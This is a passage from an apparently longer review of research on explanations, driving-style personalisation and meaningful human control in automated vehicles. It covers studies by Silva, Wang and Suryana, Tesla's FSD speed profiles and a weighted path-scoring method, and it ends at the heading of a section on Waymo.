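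The other answer is to tell passengers only what they can use. A remote operator might use detection errors to decide when to take control, and engineers can use them to improve the software, but a passenger can do very little with the knowledge that the car mistook another car for a van. Omeiza and colleagues therefore favour systems that adapt to what different people need to know. Passengers also seem to want fewer explanations. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) cites a study on real roads by Kim and colleagues, in which people preferred explanations in critical and risky situations to a continuous stream. Hamid and colleagues' results on selective speech also support this.

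These findings are about preferences, and people may prefer not to hear something they could use. It also matters who decides what is useful, because a company has an interest in classing its own faults as useless to passengers, who could complain or switch to a competitor if they knew about them.

The two answers can be partly combined. The car could leave a misidentified van out of its announcements but record the error for passengers and regulators to consult later. If a fault affects the driving, the car could alert passengers during the ride and offer to end the trip. But the software often can't detect that it has made an error, or determine which errors matter.

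### When distrust is sound

Losing confidence in a car after a wrong explanation is reasonable if the fault behind the explanation can also affect the driving. Suppose that a dangerous fault is present in 2% of scenes, and that the car gives a wrong explanation in 5% of the scenes without one. (These numbers are invented.) If the explanation relies on the same perception software as the planner, a dangerous fault might produce a wrong explanation 60% of the time. The probability of a dangerous fault after a wrong explanation is then:

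(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.20

Given the wrong explanation, a dangerous fault is ten times as likely. If separate software writes the explanations and its errors are unrelated to the planner's, a wrong explanation is equally likely with or without a dangerous fault, so the probability of a dangerous fault stays at 2%. The passenger hears the same sentence in both cars and usually can't know which kind they are in.

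Some perception errors do matter. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes a real-world test at 25 miles per hour in which a person partly blocked a stop sign and the software failed to detect the sign in time to stop safely. Confusing two types of road user can also be dangerous, since a motorcycle can do things that a bicycle can't, as Omeiza and colleagues point out. The missed stop sign is worse for a passenger in one respect, because it produces no wrong explanation, so the passenger would have to notice that the car hadn't mentioned the sign.

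People seem to treat visible errors as a warning. In an online study, *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving* (2025), participants watched clips of real automated driving that ended 0.4 seconds before what the researchers call a "micro accident". They rated an accident as more likely, and more dangerous, when the clip showed errors by the car's computer vision. They were right to be wary, but an accident was apparently also about to happen in the clips without visible errors. Omeiza and colleagues mention that participants in *Visualizing imperfect situation detection and prediction in automated vehicles* (Jansen, Colley and colleagues, 2024) were similarly sceptical after seeing how the underlying algorithms performed in challenging scenes.

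To find out whether trust is calibrated, researchers have to compare it with how well the system works. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for software that classifies skin lesions. In the study, 418 people in the UK each judged 15 of the software's predictions, and the researchers compared these judgments with its performance on the same cases. Participants struggled to distinguish their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy. Kaufman and colleagues' participants may have had similar trouble judging the explanations separately from the driving.

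Neither driving experiment allows this comparison, because the car always drove well. Testing whether trust fell further when the car drove badly would have required some rides with bad driving. The same caution applies to an older finding by Helldin and colleagues that people trusted an automated car less when it displayed its uncertainty. *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* treats this as better calibration, which is correct only if people had trusted the car too much before.

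### Wanting to take over

Nobody in either experiment took over the car. Participants in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment answered a question about a video, and the buttons in Omeiza and colleagues' experiment recorded how people felt without affecting the car. In terms of the four-part test for control, participants had no command that could change a decision, and some of what they heard was false. Taking over could not have prevented a collision, because the car avoided them all, but it might have caused one. Kaufman and colleagues warn that in Level 3 cars, a person who has lost trust because of a wrong explanation might take the wheel at a bad moment.

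To test whether explanations help people intervene, an experiment would have to let them intervene, on some rides where the car needs help and others where it doesn't. Researchers could then count how often people stepped in usefully, stepped in needlessly or failed to step in. The failures would include cases where people accepted wrong advice, which anxiety ratings can't measure.

After the ride with many errors, one participant in Omeiza and colleagues' study wanted more control at traffic lights, reasoning that people can judge better than the car whether a light is working. On a real road, a passenger might usefully correct a car that misreads a green light. In the simulator, however, the car had moved off correctly at the green light, and only its explanation was wrong.

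## Explanations and driving styles fitted to the user's preferences

Participants in the experiments with wrong explanations could not influence what the car did. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (Silva, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the turn at every intersection of a simulated city, after the car had suggested a direction and explained why. The car did the steering and braking. The researchers knew which turn was right, so they could measure inappropriate compliance, here meaning following the car's advice when it was wrong. They also wanted to know whether giving people the kind of explanation they like helps.

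### Advice that is wrong three times in ten

The city was a seven-by-seven grid of blocks with roadblocks that moved between tasks. A wrong turn led to a U-turn or a long detour. Participants had a small map showing their position and destination, but they relied on the car's advice to avoid the roadblocks.

About 30% of the time, the car suggested the opposite of the best direction and gave a flawed explanation. Good explanations mentioned the shortest path or an obstacle on the route, while flawed ones mentioned something irrelevant, such as the weather, the radio or the president's motorcade. The researchers told participants about this beforehand and advised them to do the opposite of the suggestion when they noticed a flawed explanation.

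Someone who accepts all the advice makes about 30 wrong choices in 100, so an explanation helps people control the route only if it lowers that number. Let *c* be the share of wrong advice that a person accepts and *r* the share of right advice that they reject. Then:

wrong choices in 100 = 30*c* + 70*r*

If 30 of 100 pieces of advice are wrong, a person who accepts half of the wrong advice and rejects a tenth of the right advice makes 15 + 7 = 22 wrong choices. A more suspicious person who accepts only a fifth of the wrong advice but rejects two fifths of the right advice makes 6 + 28 = 34 wrong choices, which is worse than the 30 that result from accepting everything. Low inappropriate compliance is therefore a good sign only if people don't also reject good advice.

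Anyone who applied the rule perfectly would make no wrong choices. But Silva and colleagues noticed that some people recognised a flawed explanation and followed it anyway, because the suggested turn pointed towards the destination and they hoped that "this time it will be right".

The rule also makes the task easier than it would be in a real car. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, so a flawed explanation always came with a wrong turn. Software that generates explanations after the fact would probably describe a wrong turn as the shortest route, so the explanation wouldn't reveal the mistake.

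### Sentences, maps and decision trees

The explanations were sentences, feature-importance maps or decision trees. A feature-importance map was a camera image with coloured areas marking what supposedly mattered, such as green for the suggested direction. If the sky was highlighted, the advice was wrong. A decision tree was a flowchart of true-or-false checks with the path to the suggestion highlighted. If that path included a check on rush-hour traffic, for example, the advice was wrong.

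In the first experiment, 30 people with an average age of about 24 completed nine navigation tasks, three with each form. They liked sentences best and decision trees least, and all the differences were significant (p < 0.001). They also accepted wrong advice significantly less often with sentences than with maps (p = 0.002).

The one advantage of decision trees was that people made fewer mistakes in a row with them than with either of the other forms. Silva and colleagues suggest that a flowchart makes it easier to work out what went wrong and correct one's mental model. But people also took longer to read the trees, so they may have just been more careful. The simulator paused while they decided, and a real car approaching a junction can't pause to give passengers that time.

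People did not reliably perform best with the form of explanation they liked most, so the researchers built a system that takes both preference and performance into account.

### Choosing a form for each person

After every intersection, participants answered yes or no to whether they would like more explanations of that form. The system counted these answers, and it separately counted right and wrong turns. Silva and colleagues convert each set of counts into a score for each form:

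score = −(*n*₋ × *n* / *n*₊) / *k*

Here *n* is how often the person has seen the form, *n*₋ is the number of bad results (a "no" or a wrong turn), *n*₊ is the number of good results, and *k* is how many of the three forms have had at least one bad result. A standard formula called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. The yes-or-no answers produce the preference probabilities, *d*_P, and the turns produce the performance probabilities, *d*_T. The balanced system mixes them:

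*d*_B = λ*d*_P + (1 − λ)*d*_T

The weight λ depends on a neural network that predicts which way the person will turn. If the network predicts the correct turn, λ is its confidence, so a confident prediction puts most of the weight on what the person likes. If it predicts a wrong turn, λ is one minus its confidence, which shifts the weight to what has helped the person before.

Take an invented participant who has seen each form ten times. This person said no to sentences once, to maps twice and to trees five times, but made two wrong turns with sentences, four with maps and only one with trees. The system would choose the next form with these probabilities:

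| Form | Preference only | Performance only | Balanced, right turn predicted (λ = 0.9) | Balanced, wrong turn predicted (λ = 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence | 59% | 35% | 57% | 40% |
| Map | 37% | 9% | 35% | 15% |
| Decision tree | 3% | 56% | 8% | 45% |

With three possible directions, the network's top prediction can have a probability below one half, and the formula for λ then has the opposite of the effect the researchers intended. If the top prediction has a probability of 40%, λ is 0.6 when the prediction is wrong and 0.4 when it is correct. The system therefore gives preferences more weight when the prediction is wrong.

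A bigger problem for real cars is that the system needs the correct directions, both to count mistakes and to set λ. A car that had them would just recommend the right turn. Silva and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and suggest that GPS navigation could supply them, but then the person could follow the GPS. The method might be more practical in a training session with situations whose answers are known.

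### What people liked and what helped them

The second experiment had 60 participants. After a training task and two tasks in which the system collected data about them, each person did three tasks with the balanced system and three with one alternative. The researchers also made the explanations more varied, because some people in the first experiment had memorised the correct ones.

| Alternative to the balanced system | People | Wrong advice accepted | Extra steps to the destination | "Yes" to more of the same form |
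| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preference only | 12 | Less with balanced (p = 0.018) | Fewer with balanced (p = 0.038) | Less often with balanced (p = 0.020) |
| Random form (no personalisation) | 12 | Less with balanced (p = 0.033) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
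| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The first row contains the central result. People asked for more of the explanations that matched their preferences, but with the balanced ones they accepted wrong advice less often and took more direct routes, which Silva and colleagues summarise as fewer mistakes. At the end, participants also tended to judge that the balanced system had suited their preferences better, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.12). They seem to have cared more about reaching the destination than about seeing their favourite form of explanation.

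People said yes more often to the preference-only system, which is unsurprising because it chose the forms they had already said yes to. The difference in performance is more interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers' statistical test ignores anyone who did equally well with both systems, ranks the others by the size of the difference, and adds up the ranks in one direction. For wrong advice, the published total is 21, the sum of the ranks 1 to 6. Apparently only six people differed, and all six accepted more wrong advice with the preference-only system.

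The p-values for wrong advice and extra steps also match one-sided tests, which can detect a difference in only one direction. The usual two-sided tests would give about 0.036 for wrong advice and 0.08 for extra steps in the first row, and about 0.07 for wrong advice in the second. The result is plausible, but someone should repeat the experiment with more people before a company uses it to design a car.

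The last row weakens the case for personalisation, because always showing a sentence seems to have worked about as well as the balanced system and is much simpler. Silva and colleagues see the result as encouraging, since their system could do well in a new field where nobody yet knows the best form of explanation. But 12 people are too few to show that two systems are equally good. The experiments also had no group that received advice without explanations, so they can compare explanations with each other but can't show how much any of them reduced the 30 errors.

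Under the four-part test, these participants had nearly full control over the route. They learned of each suggestion in time, they could choose another direction, and the car followed their choice. The remaining difficulty was judging whether the advice was right, and an explanation that people enjoy doesn't necessarily help them most with that.

### Learning how a person drives

Changing the form of a car's explanations doesn't change how it drives, so a passenger who wants gentler braking needs the planner to change. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model that adapts to a person's long-term driving style and to short instructions such as "I'm in a rush".

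Thirty people drove through 20 situations in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals, and filled in a questionnaire about their background, driving history and usual reasons for driving. One neural network turns the questionnaire into a list of numbers, and another does the same with a recording of the person's driving. Training makes the two lists similar if they come from the same driver and dissimilar if they don't. Afterwards, the questionnaire alone is enough to select a driving style, even for a person whose driving was not in the training data.

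The driving model, a vision-language-action model, receives this list along with the camera image, the route and any instruction. It first plans a speed and steering angle, then adds a small personal correction to each. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for acting as the driver did, which could also teach it the driver's bad habits.

For short instructions, the researchers used a different reward:

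*R* = *w*ₛ*R*_safety + *w*ₑ*R*_efficiency + *w*_c*R*_comfort

GPT-5 proposed the three weights for each combination of instruction and traffic situation, within preset bounds, and experts reviewed them. An instruction also changes the preferred speed and how sharply the car may brake or steer without losing the comfort reward. *R*_safety is 1 if the time to collision (how long until the car would hit something if nothing changed) is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The threshold also depends on the instruction. It is lower when the person wants aggressive driving, so "I'm in a rush" changes what the model learns to treat as safe.

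In simulated tests that ended at the first collision, the model averaged 22 km/h with conservative instructions and succeeded on 71.6% of routes. With aggressive instructions, it averaged 28 km/h and succeeded on 67.4%, and its overall driving score fell from 82.7 to 79.5. Wang and colleagues consider this a small loss for a clear change in style, but some drops were larger than the average. When one driver's profile was combined with an aggressive instruction in emergency-braking scenes, the score fell from 95.1 to 84.0, while the scores for three other profiles fell by two points or less.

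The model seems to reproduce recognisable driving styles. Ten evaluators compared recordings of people's own driving with the model's imitation of it and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The average ratings for ten drivers ranged from 7.0 to 8.7. For two drivers whom the researchers had left out of the training, the ratings were 7.8 and 8.0, compared with 3.9 and 3.5 for an older method.

Five evaluators also rated how well video clips matched an instruction, but these ratings are harder to trust. The new model scored between 7.2 and 9.3 out of 10, higher than its competitors. But each evaluator gave their highest ratings to the same driving style for all three models and in all four types of situation. Two favored conservative driving, two aggressive driving and one neutral driving. They were probably rating their own preferences as well as the match, which the criteria encouraged by including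 comfort and perceived safety.

None of the evaluators rode in the car, even in a simulator, so these studies can't show whether passengers felt more in control. They also don't establish whether people want a car to drive the way they do. Someone who brakes late may be comfortable with it only when they control the brake themselves.

### Profiles, numbers and spoken commands

Tesla already sells a simpler version of this. Its driver-assistance software, which needs constant supervision, has five speed profiles, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the Model S manual:

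| Profile | Driving |
| --- | --- |
| Sloth (the default) | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, adjusted to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with more lane changes |

Drivers can switch profiles with a scroll button on the steering wheel while the car is moving. They can also use the turn signal to request a lane change or a turn, choose whether the car parks or stops at the kerb, and override the software by braking or steering. These commands give them a good deal of control, but the profiles don't make the car very predictable. The manual warns drivers never to try to predict where the software will stop or continue through an intersection, because its behaviour may seem inconsistent.

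In 2021, Cristovao reported on Tesla's first three driving profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive, in *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with 'FSD Profiles'*. A later version of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* also let drivers set a maximum speed as a percentage above the limit. Version 14, released in October 2025, replaced that setting with the profiles. A driver writing for Electrek (2026) complained that "Presets are not the same as control", because the car no longer let him choose how far above the limit to drive.

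The complaint is fair, because a driver who sets a number knows what the car will do and can correct it precisely, whereas "Hurry" leaves most of the decision to the software. Part of the old setting apparently survives. A Cybertruck owner who posts as browncowboy found that drivers could still set a maximum speed, but no lower than 50 mph, which is little use on an icy city street.

Tesla doesn't plan to bring the old control back. In August 2026, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, called maximum speed control an "anti pattern", a programmers' term for a common solution that does more harm than good, according to Teslarati. He wrote that Tesla was working on learning users' "implied preferences" instead. This is close to the aim of *Drive My Way* and could spare drivers a lot of adjusting. But if the software infers a preference wrongly, the driver needs a way to see and correct the mistake.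 Silva and colleagues' experiment also suggests caution in relying on what people seem to like.

Drivers could give more precise commands by speaking than by choosing a profile. In its summer 2026 update, Tesla expanded the voice commands for Grok, the chatbot in its cars. Agarwal (2026) mentions phone calls in *Tesla's Summer Update adds smarter Grok, personalized navigation, and Caraoke scoring*, and the Chinese technology site IT之家 adds music, air conditioning and opening the glovebox. Drivers could already use Grok to add a stop or change the route.

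IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reported in July that Tesla was still developing a way for drivers to direct the car through Grok, which Elon Musk had forecast for about three months after June. Drivers would be able to use it to ask the car to turn left at a stop sign or park away from other vehicles. These requests are specific enough for a person to check whether the car followed them, which is hard to do with "drive more assertively".

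### When a preference affects other people

Some preferences affect only the people in the car, such as whether explanations are given in sentences or whether the car takes the scenic route. Speed and following distance also affect people outside the car, who have no say in which driving style is chosen.

The driver in Electrek argues that a car should be able to exceed the limit within reason, since nobody wants it to do exactly 50 km/h while the traffic around it does 60. This is partly right, because a car much slower than the surrounding traffic can cause trouble too. But at the same braking force, a car needs 44% more distance to stop from 60 km/h than from 50. Where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still doing about 33 km/h, and a pedestrian there bears most of the risk created by the driver's preference.

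One solution is to separate preferences from safety limits. The planner would first discard every path that breaks traffic law or comes too close to another road user, then use the person's preferences to choose among the rest. An instruction could still make the car accelerate sooner on an empty road, but it could not reduce the minimum time to collision, which instructions can do in *Drive My Way*. A backup layer like Waymo's could enforce these limits. Waymo also refuses riders' requests to drive faster.

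The limits would still need exceptions. Most experts favoured crossing the double solid lines to overtake the cyclist on the narrow road, so a car that never broke a traffic rule would sometimes drive worse than they recommend. The reasons for that exception include the benefit to the cyclist as well as the passenger's hurry, so a planner would have to weigh the reasons of several people.

Tesla and the US authorities largely leave it to the driver to obey the speed limit. NHTSA asked Tesla about the Mad Max profile in October 2025, after drivers reported on social media that it could exceed speed limits (Shepardson, 2025). The agency said the person behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for driving and for obeying traffic laws (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025). In Australia, the version that The Driven tested in June 2026 offered only the four profiles from Sloth to Hurry.

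Under Tesla's release notes, as reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, the driver is also responsible for the car's speed at all times, although the same update removed the precise speed setting. The driver can still brake and so has some control, but this responsibility fits poorly with Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' principle that responsibility should match a person's ability to control the system. A driver who chooses Hurry asks for faster driving but learns how fast only once the car is already going that speed.

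## Measuring meaningful human control in driving

Tesla holds the person behind the wheel responsible for the car, but that person may not be able to control it. Researchers at Delft University of Technology have tried to measure how much control such drivers have. They use the two conditions for meaningful human control: tracking (the car responds to the relevant human reasons) and tracing (its behaviour leads back to a person who understands the system and can answer for it). The philosophers who proposed these conditions didn't say how to measure them, so the Delft researchers had to choose their own measures.

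### What Tesla drivers wanted and what they got

Suryana and colleagues reused 103 interviews with people who drove with Tesla's Autopilot or a test version of Full Self-Driving, and found 99 suitable. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned a driving task, such as braking, close to a word such as "safe" or "trust". They measured tracking by judging, for each passage, whether the car had done what the driver wanted. They also judged how the driver felt about it. The table adds up their counts for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane.

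| How the driver felt | The car did what the driver wanted | The car did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trusting | 22 | 2 |
| Distrustful | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had also failed to do what they wanted. This overlap is less informative than it seems, because the judgements about safety and about the car's behaviour come from the same few sentences, and people who say they felt unsafe usually go on to describe something the car did wrong.

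In 13 passages, drivers felt safe even though the car hadn't done what they wanted. Some of these drivers relied on being able to override the car, and others assumed that its decision was better than theirs. One recalled the car moving into a lane that didn't look any faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later.

It is debatable whether tracking failed in that case. The driver wanted to get ahead, and the car did so in a way the driver wouldn't have chosen. Suryana and colleagues counted this as a failure because the manoeuvre went against the driver's expectation, but it would have been a success if they had judged it by the driver's purpose. Any measurement of tracking depends on which of a person's reasons the researcher picks.

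The most complete account of the Delft work is a doctoral dissertation by Suryana (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*. It compares what drivers said in the interviews about four safety features with Tesla's specifications. Blind-spot monitoring and lane keeping worked as specified and reassured the driver in more than 80% of the passages about them. Emergency braking and collision warnings had a more mixed record, with false alarms and failures to detect debris on the road.

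Sometimes a feature worked as Tesla intended and the driver still disliked it. One driver complained about warnings for a car turning 200 metres ahead, and another felt unsafe because the car stayed in its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. No driver was pleased with a feature that had malfunctioned. Showing that the software meets its specifications therefore doesn't prove that the car tracks the driver's reasons.

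### Accepting responsibility and being ready for it

To measure tracing, Suryana used Tesla's instructions to drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to take corrective action and remain responsible for the car. Nineteen drivers explicitly accepted this responsibility, and one said they would "lose in court" if they blamed Autopilot. No opposing view came up often enough to form its own category.

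Drivers' behavior was less consistent. Thirty-nine said they kept both hands on the wheel and 13 said they used one. Some rested a hand on it with just enough weight for the sensor to detect. Many were less alert and less ready to intervene with Autopilot on a highway than with Full Self-Driving in a city, because they trusted Autopilot more. Suryana concludes that neither system is fully under meaningful human control, and that accepting responsibility doesn't keep drivers ready to act on it.

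One of the propositions that accompany the dissertation makes the stronger claim that people will keep feeling responsible during automated driving only if they always perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, better software will make the people supervising it worse at their job because they will perceive less danger, and a company can hardly make its cars drive badly to prevent this.

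These measurements test whether drivers obey Tesla's instructions more than whether they have the understanding that tracing requires. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing where the software is likely to fail. Suryana also chose the driver as the accountable person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers, although the theory is supposed to help people judge whether that is justified. The participants came from online Tesla groups, and Tesla had used safety scores to select who could test Full Self-Driving, so they may well have been more careful than most drivers. Inattention could therefore be more common than the interviews suggest.

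### Steering together or taking turns

What drivers say in interviews may differ from what they do on the road. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, therefore recorded both behaviour and opinions in a driving simulator. They compared two ways of dividing the steering:

- In *shared control*, the driver and the software both apply force to the steering wheel, and the car follows the combined force.
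- In *traded control*, only one of them steers at a time. A light push by the driver switches off the software's steering, which gradually returns once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

The 24 participants were between 23 and 36 years old, and most were students or academics. They wore virtual-reality headsets and drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling the steering but not the pedals. They had to overtake nine slower vehicles despite oncoming traffic. After one manual drive, each person did four drives with each type of control in random order.

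On every automated drive, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect them. The car would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had told participants that the software might make such mistakes and that drivers needed to intervene. After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10.

| Measure | Shared control compared with traded control |
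| --- | --- |
| Reaction to the software's mistake | Faster (p < 0.001) |
| Strongest force the driver used | Lower (p < 0.001) |
| Number of interventions | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer (p = 0.03) |
| Force of driver and software against each other | No significant difference |
| "I had sufficient control" | Rated higher |
| "I understood the car" | Rated higher |
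| "The car and I worked together" | Rated higher |
| "The car understood me" | No significant difference |
| "I felt responsible" | No significant difference |

(The statements are shortened here.) Participants also felt safer and trusted the car more with shared control.

Suryana concludes in the dissertation that shared control supports meaningful human control better, but George and colleagues treat the comparison of ratings as exploratory because they had made no predictions about it. Their caution seems right for such a small and uniform group. They also had to detect reactions and interventions differently in the two modes, so these differing definitions may account for part of the difference in behaviour.

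### Where felt and measured control part

With shared control, drivers reacted faster, kept a larger margin from the motorcyclist and felt more in control, so measured and felt control agreed in the comparison between the two modes. But the data confirmed only one of the 15 links that George and colleagues predicted between particular behaviours and ratings: the more the driver and the software pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them (p = 0.001).

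Another link was statistically significant, but opposite to the expected direction. People reported more control when they reacted later to the software's mistake (p = 0.014). George and colleagues suggest that a late reaction requires a larger correction, which may feel more like being in control. But with 15 tests, a result this strong could easily be due to chance, so it needs to be replicated before anyone bases a theory on it.

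The ratings of how well the car understood the driver show the problem more clearly. The software followed a prerecorded path without adapting to anyone, so it couldn't have understood the drivers. They felt understood when the wheel didn't resist their steering. George and colleagues conclude that designers may be able to create a feeling of mutual understanding by carefully tuning the controls. A company could therefore get good ratings for a car that doesn't track its driver's reasons.

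How responsible participants felt was also a poor measure of their control. They rated their responsibility highly in both modes, even though they couldn't brake. George and colleagues think that telling people they were responsible was enough to make them feel responsible, even where the system limited what they could do. A high rating is weak evidence of tracing because it may only reflect the instructions participants were given.

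Participants said that gentle forces on the steering wheel helped them understand what the car was about to do. These forces had one advantage over the spoken and written explanations in other experiments, because drivers feel them as the car begins to turn, without waiting for an explanation to finish, and can resist them using the same wheel. A robotaxi passenger doesn't get this information and couldn't steer in response to it.

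### Reasons that experts want a car to consider

In the simulator and the interviews, the researchers mostly measured what drivers wanted, but other people also have reasons that a car should respond to. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, asked 18 experts, 12 from universities and six from industry, what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They sorted the answers into 13 categories:

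- obeying traffic law, behaving in socially acceptable ways, protecting the environment, treating people fairly and adapting to local customs
- minimising risk and communicating with other people on the road
- efficiency, comfort and acceptance by users and the public
- monitoring the surroundings continuously, giving clear warnings before handing over control and not depending on a constantly alert driver

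Suryana and colleagues also recorded whose reasons these were. One category can involve several groups, as when lawmakers set the traffic rules, other road users want a predictable driver, and designers have to make the car comply. The car's occupants appear mainly in reasons about comfort, efficiency, acceptance and handovers. One expert wanted a comfortable ride partly so that people wouldn't override the car, which treats a person's command as a problem for the designer to prevent.

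The experts then considered the case that CARE-Drive later gave to language models, in which a car is stuck behind a cyclist and double solid lines prohibit overtaking. In the interview version, the passenger was going to an important meeting. The experts consistently put safety first, were more flexible about the law, and weighed efficiency, comfort and public acceptance against each other.

### Turning reasons into a score

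A planner needs something more precise than a list of priorities. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, propose a method that scores each candidate path by how well it serves the people concerned. If *Sᵢ*(*T*) is how well path *T* serves person *i*, from 0 to 1, and *wᵢ* is that person's weight, then:

score(*T*) = *B* × (*w*₁*S*₁(*T*) + *w*₂*S*₂(*T*) + *w*₃*S*₃(*T*))

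The weights add up to 1. *B* is a balance factor, which is 1 if everyone has the same weight and 0 if anyone has none. A person can have several reasons with their own weights, but in the published example each has one function:

- A *policymaker* wants the car to stay in its lane.
- A *driver* doesn't want to lose time behind the cyclist.
- A *cyclist* wants enough space and doesn't want a car following for long.

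The cyclist rides at 5 km/h on a road with a 30 km/h limit, and no traffic is coming the other way. The car can pass with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. With equal weights, passing with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest.

The following numbers are invented, but they reproduce this result and show what happens when the weights change:

| Path | Policymaker | Driver | Cyclist | Equal weights | Cyclist 60%, others 20% | Policymaker 80%, others 10% |
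| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small gap | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 | **0.85** | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Medium gap | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Large gap | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.82 | **0.87** | 0.70 |
| Stay behind | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.55 | **0.89** |

The last three columns leave out the balance factor. A small gap keeps the car closer to its own lane, so it suits the policymaker better than a large one. If the policymaker's and driver's weights stay equal, raising the cyclist's weight from 33% to about 43% changes the best option from the smallest gap to the largest. Suryana and colleagues also found abrupt changes like this but don't say which weights are right. The experts' priority for safety would favour giving the cyclist more weight.

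The balance factor doesn't help with this choice, because it multiplies every path's score by the same number and so can't change which path wins under given weights. It does lower the scores when the weights are unequal. With 60% for the cyclist and 20% for each of the others, the published formula gives a factor of about 0.40, which reduces the winning score from 0.87 to 0.35. A designer who looked for the weights with the highest score would therefore choose nearly equal weights, which in the published example lead to the closest pass.

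### Value judgements outside the weights

Some of the most important value judgements are in the functions that produce the individual scores. Each metre over the centre line lowers the policymaker's score at that moment by 18%, as does each second of waiting beyond the driver's patience for the driver's score. A metre on the wrong side of the road therefore counts the same as a second of impatience, even before anyone chooses the weights.

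Each metre by which the car is too close to the cyclist also lowers the safety score by 18%. If the safe distance were 2 metres (an invented figure), a car touching the cyclist would still score 0.67 for safety at that moment. A planner should reject such a path anyway, but the function clearly penalises closeness too little. The method also averages each score over the whole path, so one dangerous second in a ten-second manoeuvre can lower the cyclist's score by at most 0.1. This probably helps to explain why the path with the smallest gap scored highest.

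These faults are fixable, and one advantage of the method is that anyone can find them by reading a few formulas. With a learned planner, nobody could look up how many seconds of delay a metre of clearance is worth. Suryana's dissertation proposes running the scoring as a supervisory layer on top of existing software. In the published simulation, the car looks for new paths when the score drops below 0.7.

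If the car uses these scores to choose its path, the scores can also faithfully explain the choice, for example that the car left a large gap because the cyclist's safety had the most weight. Suryana and colleagues also suggest working backwards from a chosen path to the weights that could have led to it. If another planner chose the path, this method gives only an after-the-fact explanation, because that planner may never have used these reasons.

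Suryana acknowledges that the work so far covers a simple overtaking scenario, the experts came mainly from Western countries, and the functions need testing against people's real preferences. The scoring also covers only tracking. Suryana found that data from the car can help assess tracking in particular situations but can't show on their own whether anyone understands and accepts their responsibility. In another proposition, Suryana predicts that nobody will ever hear the statement "This system is fully under meaningful human control".

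### A say for the person in the car

The "driver" in the scoring method wants only to avoid losing time. A robotaxi passenger might prefer to arrive late, or feel sick and want the car to slow down. The method could include these reasons, but designers would have to guess them in advance. Suppose they guessed well and built a car that served its passenger, the cyclist and the lawmaker better than any human driver, but had no stop button and took no requests. Would it be under meaningful human control?

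George and colleagues provide a basis for saying that a car can be under meaningful human control even if its passengers have little control over it. The person responsible for the car could be a policymaker who sets traffic rules, an official who certifies cars or someone at the manufacturer. They also point out that train passengers have much less control than car drivers, and correspondingly less responsibility, yet few people think this puts trains out of human control.

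This defence is stronger than it may first appear, because the cyclist is also at risk and can't control the car either. If a passenger who was late for a meeting could order the car to squeeze past, that added control would put the cyclist in more danger. A regulator can consider both people in advance, without time pressure.

But a passenger could object that the people who choose the weights aren't in the car and don't bear the physical risk, while a company may profit from faster trips. Knowing that somebody will be held responsible for a crash is little comfort to a passenger who wants to get out before it happens. The passenger chose to get in, but that was before anything went wrong, and someone who can't drive may have had few alternatives.

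The theory supports part of this objection. Tracking requires the car's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change. If a passenger falls ill during the trip and the car has no way to detect it, the car will drive on as before, however well its designers guessed what passengers usually want. If the passenger's reasons count as relevant, the car fails to track them.

So tracking requires some way for the car to learn what its passenger needs, but not necessarily a command. A camera might detect the illness, or the passenger might report it and leave the decision to the company. A right to be obeyed needs the further argument that people should be able to end a risk to themselves. That argument is strong for a request to pull over and get out, which does little harm to other people if the car first finds a safe place, but weak for a request to pass a cyclist more closely, because the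 cyclist would bear most of the risk.

Suryana suggests surveying the general public about the trade-offs a car should make. This would give passengers and cyclists some influence on the weights, but none over a particular trip. To measure control during a trip, researchers could adapt the simulator experiment by giving some passengers a reason to stop that the car doesn't know about. They could then compare how often those passengers got out where they wanted with how much control the passengers reported.

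## What a Waymo rider can see, ask and stop

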